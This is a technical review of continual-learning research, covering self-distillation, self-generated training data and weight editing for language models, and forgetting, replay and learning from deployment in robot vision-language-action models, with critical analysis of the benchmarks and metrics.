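Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, but many users have only examples of good work. Self-distillation uses such examples for on-policy training. Suppose a company wants its model to learn to call an unfamiliar software tool. The model acts first as a student, which is given only the request and writes an answer. The same model then acts as a teacher, which is also given an expert's example and assigns probabilities to the possible next words at each point in the student's answer. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

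Self-distillation works only if the model can learn well from an example in its input. On Shenfeld and colleagues' tool-use task, the model solved 42% of the problems unaided and all of them when given the matching example. The model given the example, which serves as the teacher, was also about half as far from the original model, measured by KL divergence, as a model trained with ordinary fine-tuning. When one model learned tool use, chemistry and medical reasoning in sequence, self-distillation preserved each skill, while ordinary fine-tuning lost the earlier ones.

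The advantage grew with model size. On chemistry, self-distillation did worse than ordinary fine-tuning in a model with three billion weights, but four points better with seven billion and seven points better with 14 billion. Training took about four times as long. The student can also pick up odd habits, such as starting an answer with "Based on the text..." when it hasn't seen a text. Self-distillation worked poorly for larger changes, such as turning a model that answers directly into one that reasons first.

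Wang and colleagues found much worse results with a related method, SDPO, in which the teacher sees feedback such as error messages instead of a correct example (*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, 2026). Wang and colleagues trained a model on maths, science, tool use and coding, in that order. Its score on competition maths rose from 33% to 56% in the first stage but fell to 34% by the end. Its tool-use score ended at 10%, down from 49% before the first stage. A version whose teacher changed faster collapsed after the third stage, and its scores stayed near zero. GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning, learned less at first, reaching 45% in maths, but finished above the original model in every category.

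SDPO had higher early scores, so the methods were not compared at equal success. But that doesn't explain a tool-use score 39 points below the starting level. The result shows that on-policy training alone doesn't prevent forgetting. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the dense teaching signal, because the teacher corrects every word and so also reinforces its own mistakes and formatting habits. They got better results in maths by updating the teacher only occasionally.

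*Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization* (November 2026) partially replicated the chemistry experiment with the same family of models and also found less forgetting with on-policy self-distillation than with supervised training, but by a much smaller margin. Scores on old tasks fell by about 4.5 points with self-distillation and 6.6 with supervised training, compared with 1.0 and 12.1 in the original study. A new variant, in which the teacher writes some of the words in the training answers, lost only 1.4 points and learned slightly more chemistry.

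The same study first tested a newer model, Qwen3-4B, and found little forgetting with any method. The study suggests that the model's developer had already trained it heavily for the kinds of benchmark used to measure old abilities. If so, its stable scores might not mean that its other abilities were equally well preserved.

### Training data that a model writes for itself

Training on a single document teaches a model little. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a short passage, then asked it questions about the passage without showing it the text. Its accuracy rose from 32.7% before training to 33.5% after. Their method, SEAL, instead teaches the model to write better material to train on.

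The model reads a passage and lists its implications. The system trains an adapter on these sentences and tests the adapted model on questions about the passage. It does this for five different lists, then trains the model to write lists more like the one that scored best. After two rounds with 50 passages each, accuracy on new passages was 47.0%. The model's lists gave 39.7% before it was trained to write them, so about half of the improvement came simply from rewriting the passage. Lists by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, gave 46.3%.

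These figures come from separate updates, each for one passage. When the model learned 200 passages in a single training run, accuracy was 43.8%. When it learned passages one after another, accuracy on earlier ones gradually declined. SEAL rewards a model for learning the current passage and includes nothing to protect the others. Zweiger and colleagues suggest penalising forgetting in the reward. The method also takes a lot of computation, because scoring one list requires training and testing a model for 30 to 45 seconds, and it needs a set of questions for every passage.

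### Editing weights without training

In November 2026, several researchers changed model weights without a training run on the new task. In *Can we compress backpropagation into a model?*, Cohen and Shapira (2026) built a network that takes a one-paragraph task description and produces a weight update for a language model with two billion weights. The update raised the score on 59 of 75 benchmarks and lowered it on eight. When both methods were given the same 16 examples, the update beat a trained LoRA on 24 benchmarks and lost on 14. These counts only measure success on the described task, so they don't show whether the model's other abilities got worse.

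Cohen and Shapira also describe an experiment by Takehi and others in which a frontier model edited a much smaller one, Qwen3.5-0.8B. Daily Baltic's *AI model repairs weaker system by changing a fraction of its weights* (2026) identifies the editor as GPT-6 Astra. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and the small model's score on a maths benchmark rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The edit cut the share of answers that ran on until they reached the length limit from 93% to 33%, without teaching the model any mathematics. That reduction is more than enough to explain the higher score.

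A low score in the first step of the procedure may mean that the model lacks a skill or that something prevents it from using a skill it has. An update can fix the second problem without adding any knowledge. Testing the model on facts about recent events avoids this ambiguity.

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), an open model with 27 billion weights examined its own wrong answers, edited its own weights and became 6.6 percentage points more accurate on problems it had never seen. In one family of models, only the largest managed this, while the smaller ones made no edit or made edits that damaged them. If the ability keeps growing with size, a deployed model could eventually correct some of its faults using only the kind of computation it uses to answer questions.

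### Test-time training on long inputs

Weights can also serve as short-term memory. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, built models that train on a long document as they read it. The model can look back directly over only the last 8,000 tokens. After each block of 1,000, it updates some of its weights to predict that block better:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × average gradient of the prediction error

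The gradient is the direction in which the error rises fastest, so subtracting it reduces the error. Adding this step to an ordinary model helped little in a small trial. Tandon and colleagues therefore chose the starting weights by simulating such updates during the original training, so that the model learned to benefit from them. Only the last quarter of the model's layers change, and each of those has a second part that stays frozen to protect older knowledge.

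With three billion weights, the model predicted text in books at least as well as a standard model that could look back over the whole document, and it was 2.7 times faster with 128,000 tokens. But it remembered details poorly. When the researchers hid a passkey in a text of that length, the standard model found it 99% of the time and the new one 6%. That is close to the 6.25% chance that a randomly placed passkey falls within the last 8,000 tokens, the part of the text still in view. At 64,000 and 32,000 tokens, the new model's scores were 13% and 24%, again close to the share in view. The weights apparently kept the style and subject of the document but almost none of the passkeys.

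A database agent that learned this way might get better at predicting a company's queries and still forget what status 9 means. An evaluator should therefore test exact recall separately from prediction. The model also starts each document from the same weights, so it carries nothing over to the next.

### Loss of plasticity

To measure loss of plasticity, the reduced ability to learn new tasks, an evaluator can train two copies of a network on the same new task for the same time, one fresh and one that has already learned a long series of tasks:

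loss of plasticity on task k = fresh copy's score − experienced copy's score

If the fresh copy reaches 80% and the experienced copy reaches 70%, the loss is ten percentage points, regardless of how well either performs on earlier tasks. The measure can miss a real loss when the earlier tasks also taught the experienced copy something useful for the new task, so the series should include tasks that have little in common.

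*Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) demonstrated the problem with thousands of tasks made from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Standard networks became worse, sometimes much worse, at learning new tasks. The study's remedy, continual backpropagation, trains the network in the normal way but keeps resetting selected parts of it to fresh starting values, which restores some of the variety of a new network. It prevented this decline in the study's image experiments and in a preliminary reinforcement learning experiment.

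The cause seems to involve the nonlinear steps between a network's layers. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) cites experiments by Dohare and others, published in 2021 and 2024, in which simple linear models kept learning without this loss. It also provides evidence that deep networks keep learning when their nonlinear steps are removed. But a network without those steps can represent only very simple relationships, so the study looks for a design between a fully linear network and an ordinary nonlinear one.

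Researchers disagree about whether this matters for large pretrained models. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points to techniques that reduce the loss and argues that the field's traditional concerns turned out to be the wrong ones. The language model experiments above use transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, but they can't settle the question because they cover only three or four skills in a row, compared with thousands of tasks in the image experiments. SDPO's collapse left a model unable to learn its fourth skill, but that followed a sudden breakdown in training, not a gradual decline.

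Reinforcement learning seems to protect old abilities best, but earlier researchers found that reinforcement learners also showed some of the clearest losses of plasticity, the ability to keep learning. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* attributes this to the way the training data keeps changing as the learner's own behaviour changes. A developer who relies on reinforcement learning for years of updates should measure both how well the model retains old abilities and how well it can still learn new ones.

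### Conditions missing from the tests

Most of these experiments use models with 1 to 14 billion weights, and it isn't clear how the results would change in larger ones. Self-distillation improved with model size, which suggests that results from small models may understate what it can do. But a frontier model has many more abilities that training could damage, and six benchmarks would cover only a small share of them.

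The training material is also unusually clean. For the chemistry task, Shenfeld and colleagues had another model write up to eight answers to each question and kept one that was correct. Lin and colleagues supplied true statements with many paraphrases. A deployed model would have to learn from corrections that are brief, sometimes wrong, and sometimes contradictory. Shenfeld and colleagues leave learning from noisy examples and user conversations for future work. A realistic test would also revise some facts later, to see whether the model replaces the old version or mixes the two.

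It is also uncertain whether changing the weights is worthwhile for facts. In the natural disaster test, self-distillation got 89% of answers right in every detail, compared with 80% for ordinary fine-tuning. The original model got 91% when it could read the right article, with no training and no risk of forgetting, though its search system always found that article. Lin and colleagues accept that retrieval is the natural solution for facts today, but argue that weight updates should matter more for reasoning and coding, where it is harder to find the right past example. To test that claim, researchers would need to choose a skill that improves with experience, then compare a model trained on the experience with the same model given good notes about it.

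## Testing robots on sequences of new tasks

Robots are a natural place to test skills that should be stored in a model's weights, because a written note conveys little about how to fold a towel. But they are much harder to test than language models, because people usually have to supply a robot's training data by hand, whereas a language model can practise on text it writes itself. For *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) recorded 4,000 demonstrations of ten tasks by having people steer one robot arm while a second arm copied it.

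Every test also takes time on a physical machine. With ten tasks, testing the robot after each stage on everything it has learned means filling 55 cells of the score matrix. At 20 trials per cell, that is 1,100 trials, and someone has to put the objects back after each one. Running 20 trials per cell still gives an imprecise score. If a robot succeeds 80% of the time, the standard error is about nine percentage points, compared with two points over 500 trials in a simulator.

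A simulator can check automatically whether the bowl is on the plate, but on a real table a person has to judge. Zhu and colleagues award points for each step. When stacking one bowl on another, the robot earns one point each for reaching the bowl, lifting it, moving it above the other and leaving it stable. It loses half a point if it knocks over the target bowl or, in another task, badly crushes the box it has to fill. A real arm that learns by trying random movements may also break things, so most research has used simulators.

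### Continual World and LIBERO

In Continual World, which Wołczyk and colleagues released in 2021, a simulated arm learns ten tasks in a fixed order, including hammering, closing a tap and placing an object on a shelf. It then goes through all ten again. It learns each task by trial and error over a million steps, and succeeds if the object ends up close enough to its target. The main scores are the final average, forgetting and a version of forward transfer:

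forward transfer = (area with earlier tasks − area without) / (1 − area without)

Each area is the robot's average success rate while it trains on the task. If that average is 0.50 when the robot starts fresh and 0.60 when it has already trained on other tasks, forward transfer is the gain of 0.10 divided by the largest possible gain, 0.50, which is 0.2. This is normalised gain applied to a whole learning curve. From tests on pairs of tasks, Wołczyk and colleagues estimated that a good method should reach a forward transfer of at least 0.46 on the full sequence. Existing methods often controlled forgetting but had difficulty beating simple baselines on forward transfer.

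The test leaves out much of what makes robotics difficult. The policy, the network that chooses the robot's movements, receives 12 coordinates instead of camera images. It also has a separate output layer for each task, so the experimenter in effect tells it which task it is doing. *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Modulating Masks* (2022) notes that the original tasks had faults in their reward functions, which a second version fixed, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

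*LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark of 130 simulated tasks, each with camera images, written instructions and 50 human demonstrations for the robot to imitate. Three sequences of ten tasks vary one thing at a time. The Spatial sequence changes where the bowl is, the Object sequence changes what to pick up, and the Goal sequence changes what to do with the same objects. The other 100 tasks mix all three kinds of change, and ten long ones from this group form a fourth sequence, called LIBERO-Long or LIBERO-10.

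The LIBERO measures use the score matrix, with R(t,k) as the success rate on task k after training on task t:

forward transfer on task k = mean of R(k,k,e) for e = 0, 5, …, 50

negative backward transfer on task k = mean of R(k,k) − R(t,k) over all later tasks t

area under the curve for task k = mean of the forward transfer on task k and R(t,k) for all later tasks t

Here R(k,k,e) is the success rate on the current task after e training passes through the demonstrations, and R(k,k) is the highest of those 11 success rates. The benchmark averages each measure over all the tasks. A positive value for negative backward transfer means forgetting.

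LIBERO's forward transfer mostly measures how quickly the robot learns the current task. Unlike Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's older measure, it doesn't subtract a baseline, so a robot that had never seen another task would still get a positive score. A robot that reaches a success rate of 0.9 by the second checkpoint and stays there has a forward transfer of 0.82, while one that improves steadily to 0.9 at the last checkpoint has 0.45.

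The area under the curve combines learning and retention, which can change the ranking. On the Goal suite, a small policy scored as follows:

| Method | Forward transfer | Negative backward transfer | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Experience replay | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| PackNet (separate weights for each task) | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.75 |

Ordinary fine-tuning learned fastest but forgot almost everything. PackNet did best, but on the long tasks its forward transfer was only 0.22 and replay did better, perhaps because PackNet gave each task too small a share of the network. Liu, Zhu and colleagues found that pretraining on the 90 short tasks could make later learning worse. Three years later, researchers found roughly the opposite with much larger models.

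### Large pretrained models and small policies

Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, compared two VLAs, Pi0 and GR00T N1.5, with three small policies. The VLAs have about three billion weights each and the small policies 15 to 26 million. All of them learned LIBERO's ten-task sequences from demonstrations, with replay of a fixed sample from each old task. Averaged over Spatial, Object and Goal, the negative backward transfer was:

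| Model | 20% of old data | 2% | 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pi0 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| Small diffusion policy | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Small transformer | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Small vision transformer | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.60 |

The VLAs' advantage is clearest when 2% of the old data is replayed, where they forgot less than half as much as the small policies. But with 0.2%, every model forgot most of what it had learned. With no replay, Pi0 and GR00T scored 0.70 and 0.75 on the Object suite. A penalty on changes to important weights barely helped. So the result is that large VLAs need much less replay than small policies, a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests.

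The last column also makes GR00T look worse than the small vision transformer, mainly because GR00T had a higher success rate just after learning. Liu, Kim and colleagues correct for this by dividing each loss by that rate. On LIBERO-10 with 0.2% replay, GR00T lost 0.77 from a success rate of 0.85 and the small transformer lost 0.34 from 0.37, so both forgot about nine tenths of what they had learned.

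With plenty of replay, size may be enough to protect old tasks, while pretraining seems to help mainly with new ones. A copy of Pi0 that started from random weights also forgot nothing with 20% replay, but its success rate was 0.66, compared with 0.86 for the pretrained model. Smaller copies forgot more. With little replay, pretraining also reduced forgetting.

Some of the lost skills were easy to restore. Pi0 needed only 6% to 11% of the original training steps to regain its best score on an old task, whereas the small transformer needed 33% to 187%. Liu, Kim and colleagues conclude that Pi0 had kept the knowledge relevant to the old task. That seems likely, but learning the next, similar task may also have made the old one easier to learn. To separate the two explanations, researchers could train a copy of Pi0 on the next task without first training it on the old one, then measure how quickly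 it learns the old one.

### Reinforcement learning without replay

A VLA can apparently retain old tasks without replay if it learns by reinforcement. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA with seven billion weights on one simulated task after another, updating only a low-rank adapter. Negative backward transfer was between −2.4 and 1.0 percentage points on three LIBERO suites. Final success rates were 81% to 93%, at most five points below those of a model trained on all the tasks together. Changing the task order made little difference, and retention stayed high in a sequence of 30 tasks.

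They then removed one ingredient at a time on the Spatial suite:

| Set-up | Final success (%) | Negative backward transfer (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 81.2 | 0.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement | 29.9 | 78.7 |
| Small policy instead of a VLA | 13.1 | 11.4 |
| No adapter | 7.3 | 40.9 |

Reinforcement learning also reduced forgetting in language models, but in these robot tests it wasn't enough without both the adapter and the large model. The small policy's forgetting score of 11.4 is fairly low only because the policy learned so little.

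Training time is a serious obstacle outside a simulator. Hu and colleagues mention 50,000 training episodes. If each took a minute, a real robot arm would have to run day and night for about 35 days.

### LifeLong-RFT on a real robot

LifeLong-RFT, the method that Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) present in *Towards Long-Lived Robots*, avoids this cost by never running the robot during training. At each point in a recorded demonstration, the model proposes eight short sequences of movements. The method compares each proposal with what the person did and makes the better ones more likely:

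reward = 0.7 × share of matching action codes + 0.3 × closeness of the movements + 0.1 if the format is valid

The model therefore learns from its own proposals, as in other reinforcement learning, but the reward depends on how closely they resemble the demonstration, not on whether the robot completes the task. This means the robot isn't rewarded for finding a better method than the person's.

On a real arm, the model learned to pick up a banana, pick up bread, pull a drawer and hang a decorative knot, in sequence. It had 20 demonstrations of each new task and replayed five of each old one. With 20 trials per task at each test, the same VLA scored as follows, in per cent:

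| Measure | Supervised fine-tuning | LifeLong-RFT |
|---|---|---|
| Forward transfer | 56.3 | 80.0 |
| Negative backward transfer | 18.3 | 6.1 |
| Area under the curve | 44.2 | 75.9 |

Forward transfer has yet another meaning here, the success rate just after training on each task. The area would equal forward transfer if the robot never forgot anything, so the gap between them measures forgetting. That gap is 56.3 − 44.2 = 12.1 points for the supervised model and 4.1 for LifeLong-RFT. Of LifeLong-RFT's 31.7-point lead in area, 23.7 points come from better learning and only 8.0 from better retention.

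The evidence for better learning is also stronger than the evidence for better retention. If the trials are independent, the standard error is about 7 for the 23.7-point difference in learning and about 8 for the 12.2-point difference in negative backward transfer. Judging from the real-robot trials alone, the improvement in retention could be due to chance. The simulated results make it more believable, because negative backward transfer fell on all four LIBERO suites, though it fell much more on Goal (from 25.2 to 3.1) than on the long tasks (from 17.3 to 12.8).

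### Separating learning from retention in one table

Zhu and colleagues used more data, with 500 demonstrations for each of five one-armed tasks, and a newer version of Pi0. These are the scores out of 100 at the end of training:

| Training | Stack bowls | Hang cup | Press button | Fold towel | Push box | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each task | 100 | 97.5 | 100 | 52 | 85 | 86.9 |
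| All tasks together | 97.5 | 95 | 33.3 | 92 | 95 | 82.6 |
| In sequence, no replay | 20 | 0 | 20 | 32 | 85 | 31.4 |
| In sequence, with replay | 100 | 95 | 100 | 96 | 95 | 97.2 |

Without replay, the model learned the first four tasks and then forgot them. Its final scores alone can't distinguish this from never having learned the tasks, but backward transfer can. The four tasks end at an average of 18 and backward transfer is −81, so they averaged 99 just after the model trained on each one. With replay, the same tasks end at 97.75 and backward transfer is +1.5, so they averaged about 96 just after training. Both models learned the tasks almost perfectly, and the gap between their final scores comes from how well they retained them.

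Forward transfer is the score just after training on a task minus the score of the separate model for that task, averaged over tasks two to five. It was +11.6 without replay and +11.4 with it. Without replay, almost all of the improvement came from the towel, so the average doesn't show that earlier tasks generally helped with later ones. The four differences add up to about 46 points, but the cup could improve by at most 2.5, the button was already at 100 and the box stayed at 85. Either the earlier tasks helped the model fold towels, or the separate towel model had a bad run. We can't tell which from a single random seed.

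A similar problem affects the surprising result that learning the tasks in sequence with replay beat training on all of them together. In the one-armed tasks, most of that difference comes from the button task. The two-armed tasks are better evidence because joint training scored lower on all five.

The model needed very little replay to retain old tasks. The standard setting stored 100 demonstrations in total, shared among the old tasks. With ten in total, backward transfer was still slightly positive, but with one per old task it was about −9. Backward transfer was highest, at +8.7, when half of the training batches were old examples, but the model learned new tasks less well in that setting. Part of that high figure may come from tasks on which the model did poorly at first and improved later.

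Zhu and colleagues also trained one model on all ten tasks, alternating between one-armed and two-armed ones. The standard replay schedule failed, so they had to replay more often and favour the two-armed tasks. With those changes, backward transfer was only −2.7. A robot in a home would need a schedule that works without anyone knowing in advance which tasks are coming.

### Old tasks in changed scenes

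All these tests measure old skills in the scenes where the robot learned them. In *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026) repeated the Pi0 experiment with 1,000 stored samples per task and again found almost no forgetting. They then tested the same tasks after changing the camera angle, lighting, background, object layout, instruction wording or robot's starting position, or adding sensor noise. Negative backward transfer rose to 0.40 on Spatial, 0.48 on Object, 0.42 on Goal and 0.16 on LIBERO-10. Success in the changed scenes often fell to nearly zero after the model learned one or two more tasks.

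The lower figure for LIBERO-10 reflects low initial success in the changed scenes, since most later scores there were zero.

A plausible explanation is that the stored examples show only the original scenes, so replay protects the task only as it looked in training. The model may still have the knowledge, since Ruiz and colleagues could recover the positions of objects from its internal activity. They tested one model with one random seed, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, the result is a good reason to be cautious about the near-perfect retention on real robots, which may also hold only for the scenes used in training. Reinforcement learning might do better. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, it raised success on tasks outside the Spatial training sequence from 51.5% to 57.1%, whereas supervised fine-tuning reduced success to 1.1%.

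Robot training can also damage abilities that robot tasks don't test. In *TwinBrainVLA* (2026), a vision-language model's score on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell which objects are in a picture, fell from 88.87% to 0.04% after training only on robot data. The questions are yes-or-no, so guessing would score about 50%. A score near zero suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers, though it may still have recognised some of the objects.

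### Short sequences and clean simulators

Ten tasks are too few to show what happens over years of use, and some tests add even fewer. In *RIFAR* (2026) and LifeLong-RFT's simulated test, the model trains on six LIBERO tasks together, then on only four more in sequence. *Towards Human-like Physical Intelligence* (2026) acknowledges similar limits in its own evaluation and recommends longer and more varied sequences, several random task orders, and instructions as vague as those real users give.

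The experimenters also decide when each task starts and ends, and replay methods use those boundaries to choose what to store. A household robot would get a mixture of jobs, with no signal that a new one had begun. It would also have to revise what it had learned when someone moved the mugs to another cupboard, but in these sequences the right way to do a task never changes.

Zhu and colleagues describe two further problems with simulated results. A VLA's pretraining data may include the benchmark's tasks, in which case good retention partly reflects what the model already knew. Some studies also calculate the scale of the robot's movements from all the tasks in the sequence before training starts, which gives the model information about future tasks.

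Simulators also leave out wear and most clutter. Wołczyk and colleagues mention hardware wear as a reason to study continual learning, but their simulated arm never wears out. *CRoSS* (Denker, 2026) offers more realistic physics, a wheeled robot and many more task variations, which should at least make the sequences less uniform. But in most of these studies, with real or simulated arms, the robot learns from demonstrations people recorded for the purpose, not from its own successes and failures at work.

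## Measuring robots that learn from their own work

A robot that assembles 15 boxes an hour makes 120 attempts in an eight-hour shift, several times as many as most of the real-robot tests above used per task. Every job is both practice and a test, as it is for a deployed language agent, and *Embodied lifelong learning for decision making* (Mendez Mendez, 2023) describes household robots the same way. The trials therefore take little extra effort to run, but they are harder to interpret than laboratory trials because people keep helping the robot and the work keeps changing.

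### Success, speed and human help

The success rate is the share of attempts that succeed within a time limit. It ignores speed, so companies also measure throughput, the number of jobs finished successfully per hour:

throughput = success rate / average hours per attempt, including failed attempts

A robot that succeeds 95% of the time and takes four minutes per attempt finishes about 14 jobs an hour. One that succeeds 85% of the time in two and a half minutes finishes about 20. The faster robot is better for folding cardboard, where a failure wastes one sheet, but probably not for carrying hot coffee.

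Both numbers can look good because a person keeps stepping in. The evaluator should therefore count interventions both per hour and per job. For example, a robot that doubles its speed but needs 50% more interventions per hour needs 25% fewer per job.

To measure the speed of learning, an evaluator can calculate how much experience it takes to halve the failures:

halving time = hours of experience / log₂(failure rate before / failure rate after)

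If 60 hours of practice reduce a robot's failure rate from 20% to 5%, the rate has halved twice, so the halving time is 30 hours. This measure treats an increase in success rate from 98% to 99% as equal to one from 80% to 90%, which makes sense for a robot that has to work unattended. It also assumes that learning is steady, which is often false.

### How Recap labels good and bad actions

In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at Physical Intelligence, the company behind Pi0, used a method called Recap to train a VLA on real jobs. In a post about π∗0.6 (2025), the company explains why demonstrations aren't enough. A robot that imitates people makes small mistakes, which put it in situations the demonstrations don't cover, where it makes larger mistakes. Its own attempts cover those situations, but if it simply copied them, it would learn to repeat its mistakes.

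Recap first trains the VLA and a second network, the value function, on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots. The value function estimates how well a task is going. Recap then trains the VLA further on demonstrations of one task, and the robot begins to attempt that task itself. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. During some attempts, an expert also watches and takes over by remote control when the robot makes a mistake.

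The value function learns from these records to predict how many steps remain until success, written as a negative number. Failed attempts get a very low value. The change in value then gives each action a score, called its advantage:

advantage = value 50 steps later − value now − 50

The arms receive 50 commands a second, so this compares moments one second apart. Suppose a robot is making espresso and the value function predicts 5,000 more steps. If the prediction falls to 4,900 a second later, the advantage is −4,900 + 5,000 − 50 = 50, because the robot made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps. If the robot instead grips the coffee holder at a bad angle, the prediction might rise to 5,400, for an advantage of −450. The robot may not fail until much later, when the holder won't fit into the machine, but the grip that caused the failure gets the low score.

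Recap labels roughly the best 40% of the robot's actions as positive and the rest as negative. Human corrections always count as positive, although Amin and colleagues acknowledge that even experts intervene with uneven quality. The VLA trains on all of these actions, with the label as extra text in its input. When the robot is working, the VLA always receives the positive label, so it produces the kind of action it has learned to associate with progress. The cut-off also controls what the robot improves at. For T-shirts and shorts, which the robot already folded reliably but slowly, Amin and colleagues labelled only the best 10% of actions as positive.

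Each round of training starts from the original pretrained model and uses all the data collected for the task so far. Amin and colleagues found that this avoided drift over several rounds. The robot's experience therefore accumulates in the stored data, and the model's weights stay fixed while the robot works, much as in Cursor's loop for its coding model.

### What practice added

| Task | Time limit | Robot's experience | Change from practice |
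|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 200 s | Two rounds of 300 attempts | Throughput up 50% |
| Varied laundry | 500 s | 450 attempts alone, 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved |
| Double espresso | 200 s | 414 attempts alone, 429 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved |
| Box assembly | 600 s | Two rounds of 600 attempts alone and 360 with corrections | Throughput doubled |

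The baseline is the same model after demonstrations but before any practice. Final success rates were above 90% on every task except varied laundry, which Amin and colleagues scored on button-up shirts, one of the hardest items.

The box robot's throughput fell after the first round of practice and doubled only after the second, so an evaluator who stopped after the first would have concluded that practice slowed it down. Most of its remaining failures came from running out of time, so its success rate partly measures speed. With a longer time limit, the measured benefit of practice would probably have been smaller.

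The T-shirt task gives the clearest evidence that a robot can learn from its own attempts, because nobody corrected the robot during them. It also took little experience, since 300 attempts with a limit of 200 seconds each add up to at most 17 robot-hours, not counting resets. Amin and colleagues also gave the same data to two other learning methods, and both achieved much lower throughput, so the learning method matters as well as the amount of data.

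In a stricter test, the robot had to fold one orange T-shirt with the collar facing up. After two rounds it succeeded 97% of the time, though what produced this result is less clear. According to the main text, it came from reinforcement learning with no corrections, but the appendix lists 658 attempts with corrections for the same experiment.

Each final model specializes in one task and was tested only on that task, so the tests would not reveal any loss of other skills. No one tested whether the experts could have achieved as much by recording more demonstrations in the same hours.

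Only the company itself, Physical Intelligence, has reported the longest runs. It says the robot made espresso from 5:30 in the morning until 11:30 at night, folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home, and assembled 59 boxes for a chocolate factory. The paper, however, gives 13 hours for the espresso run. These runs are good evidence of endurance, but they can't show how much the robot learned because there are no matching runs from before it practiced.

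### Sixteen robots and one shared model

In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) pooled the experience of 16 two-armed robots made by the Chinese company AgiBot in a single model, so that each robot could learn from the others. The robots practised eight tasks, including restocking shelves, making tea and packing shoes, for four hours, or about 60 robot-hours in total. A central computer trained the model on their attempts and sent them new weights every 50 training steps. A person could take over when a robot needed help.

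| Training | Four shop tasks and four long tasks | Long tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Recap | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Imitating successful online attempts | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| New method, before going online | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| New method, after going online | 0.95 | 0.91 |

The last two rows are the most informative because the second-to-last model is the one the robots started with. Practice reduced the average shortfall from 0.12 to 0.05, a halving time of about 48 robot-hours. That figure includes the effect of whatever the model learned from human takeovers.

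Human judges scored the long tasks step by step, giving 1 point for each completed step, or half a point if it was slightly flawed or needed one retry. A robot can therefore score 0.91 and still leave many jobs unfinished. If each step had an independent 91% chance of success, a robot would finish a five-step job 62% of the time and an eight-step job only 47% of the time. Errors may well cluster in the same attempts, which would make the real figures higher. But a customer would want to know how often the robot finishes the whole job, and the step scores don't show that.

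Wang and colleagues also found that attempts at the long tasks took 24 seconds less on average than with the model trained on demonstrations alone. They counted each failed attempt as taking the full time limit, so part of the improvement comes from fewer failures rather than faster movements.

### A fleet of 96

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) used up to 96 AgiBot robots, with no human corrections during the main learning stage. Before that stage, the models had learned from demonstrations and corrections. During it, the robots repeatedly attempted their task while people marked the results and reset the scene.

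When an attempt failed, the system took up to three seconds of camera images and joint positions from just before the end. It searched successful attempts by any robot in the fleet for the ten most similar moments, then trained the model more often on what the robots did in those moments. The final tests used two robots that had contributed no training data, with 60 attempts each.

| Task | Robots learning | Failures before (%) | Failures after (%) |
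|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Folding clothes | 16 | 14.2 | 1.7 |
| Charging a phone | 16 | 40.0 | 2.5 |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 18.3 | 6.7 |
| Packaging a phone | 96 | 20.8 | 1.7 |

The flower result doesn't show improvement by itself, because failures fell only from two in 120 attempts to one. The other four improvements are much too large to be chance. The models also beat six people operating the robots remotely by an average of 16.7 percentage points, so their demonstrations would have been a poor way to teach the models the last few percentage points of reliability.

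The 96 robots worked 660 robot-hours between mid-morning and early evening, which gives a halving time of about 180 robot-hours, or just under two hours for the whole fleet. The final test had only two failures, so the halving time could plausibly be anywhere from about 120 to 360 robot-hours. A separate run with 16 robots, each working as long as a robot in the large fleet, reduced failures to 13.3%, which implies a similar halving time of about 170 robot-hours.

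This result doesn't necessarily hold for smaller fleets. With eight robots, the phone-packaging and stool models ended up worse than they started. *Learning from Fleet Experience* suggests that a small fleet's successes may not cover enough of the situations in which the model fails. A company that tries this on a few robots could conclude that it doesn't work, or damage a model that was working well enough.

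Choosing the right experience to train on mattered even with 16 robots. Training the system to imitate all its successful phone-packaging attempts equally lowered its success rate from 79.2% to 64.2%. When the system searched for moments similar to the failures, training raised the rate to 86.7% instead.

Both fleet studies report better results than Recap, but each tested its own adaptation of Recap, so the comparisons don't establish which method is better. *Learning from Fleet Experience* gave Recap one round of training on a fixed dataset, whereas the box robot at Physical Intelligence had needed two rounds before its throughput improved.

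The human work is also easy to overlook. The fleet finished 9,834 attempts in the 96-robot run, about 24 a minute, and people had to judge each one and reset the scene. Removing expert corrections saves skilled labour, but the judging and resetting still take a lot of labour for a single phone-box task. Outside the lunch break, an average of 65 of the 96 robots were working. Faults accounted for only 1.3% of robot time, so most of the idle time must have had other causes, such as waiting for resets.

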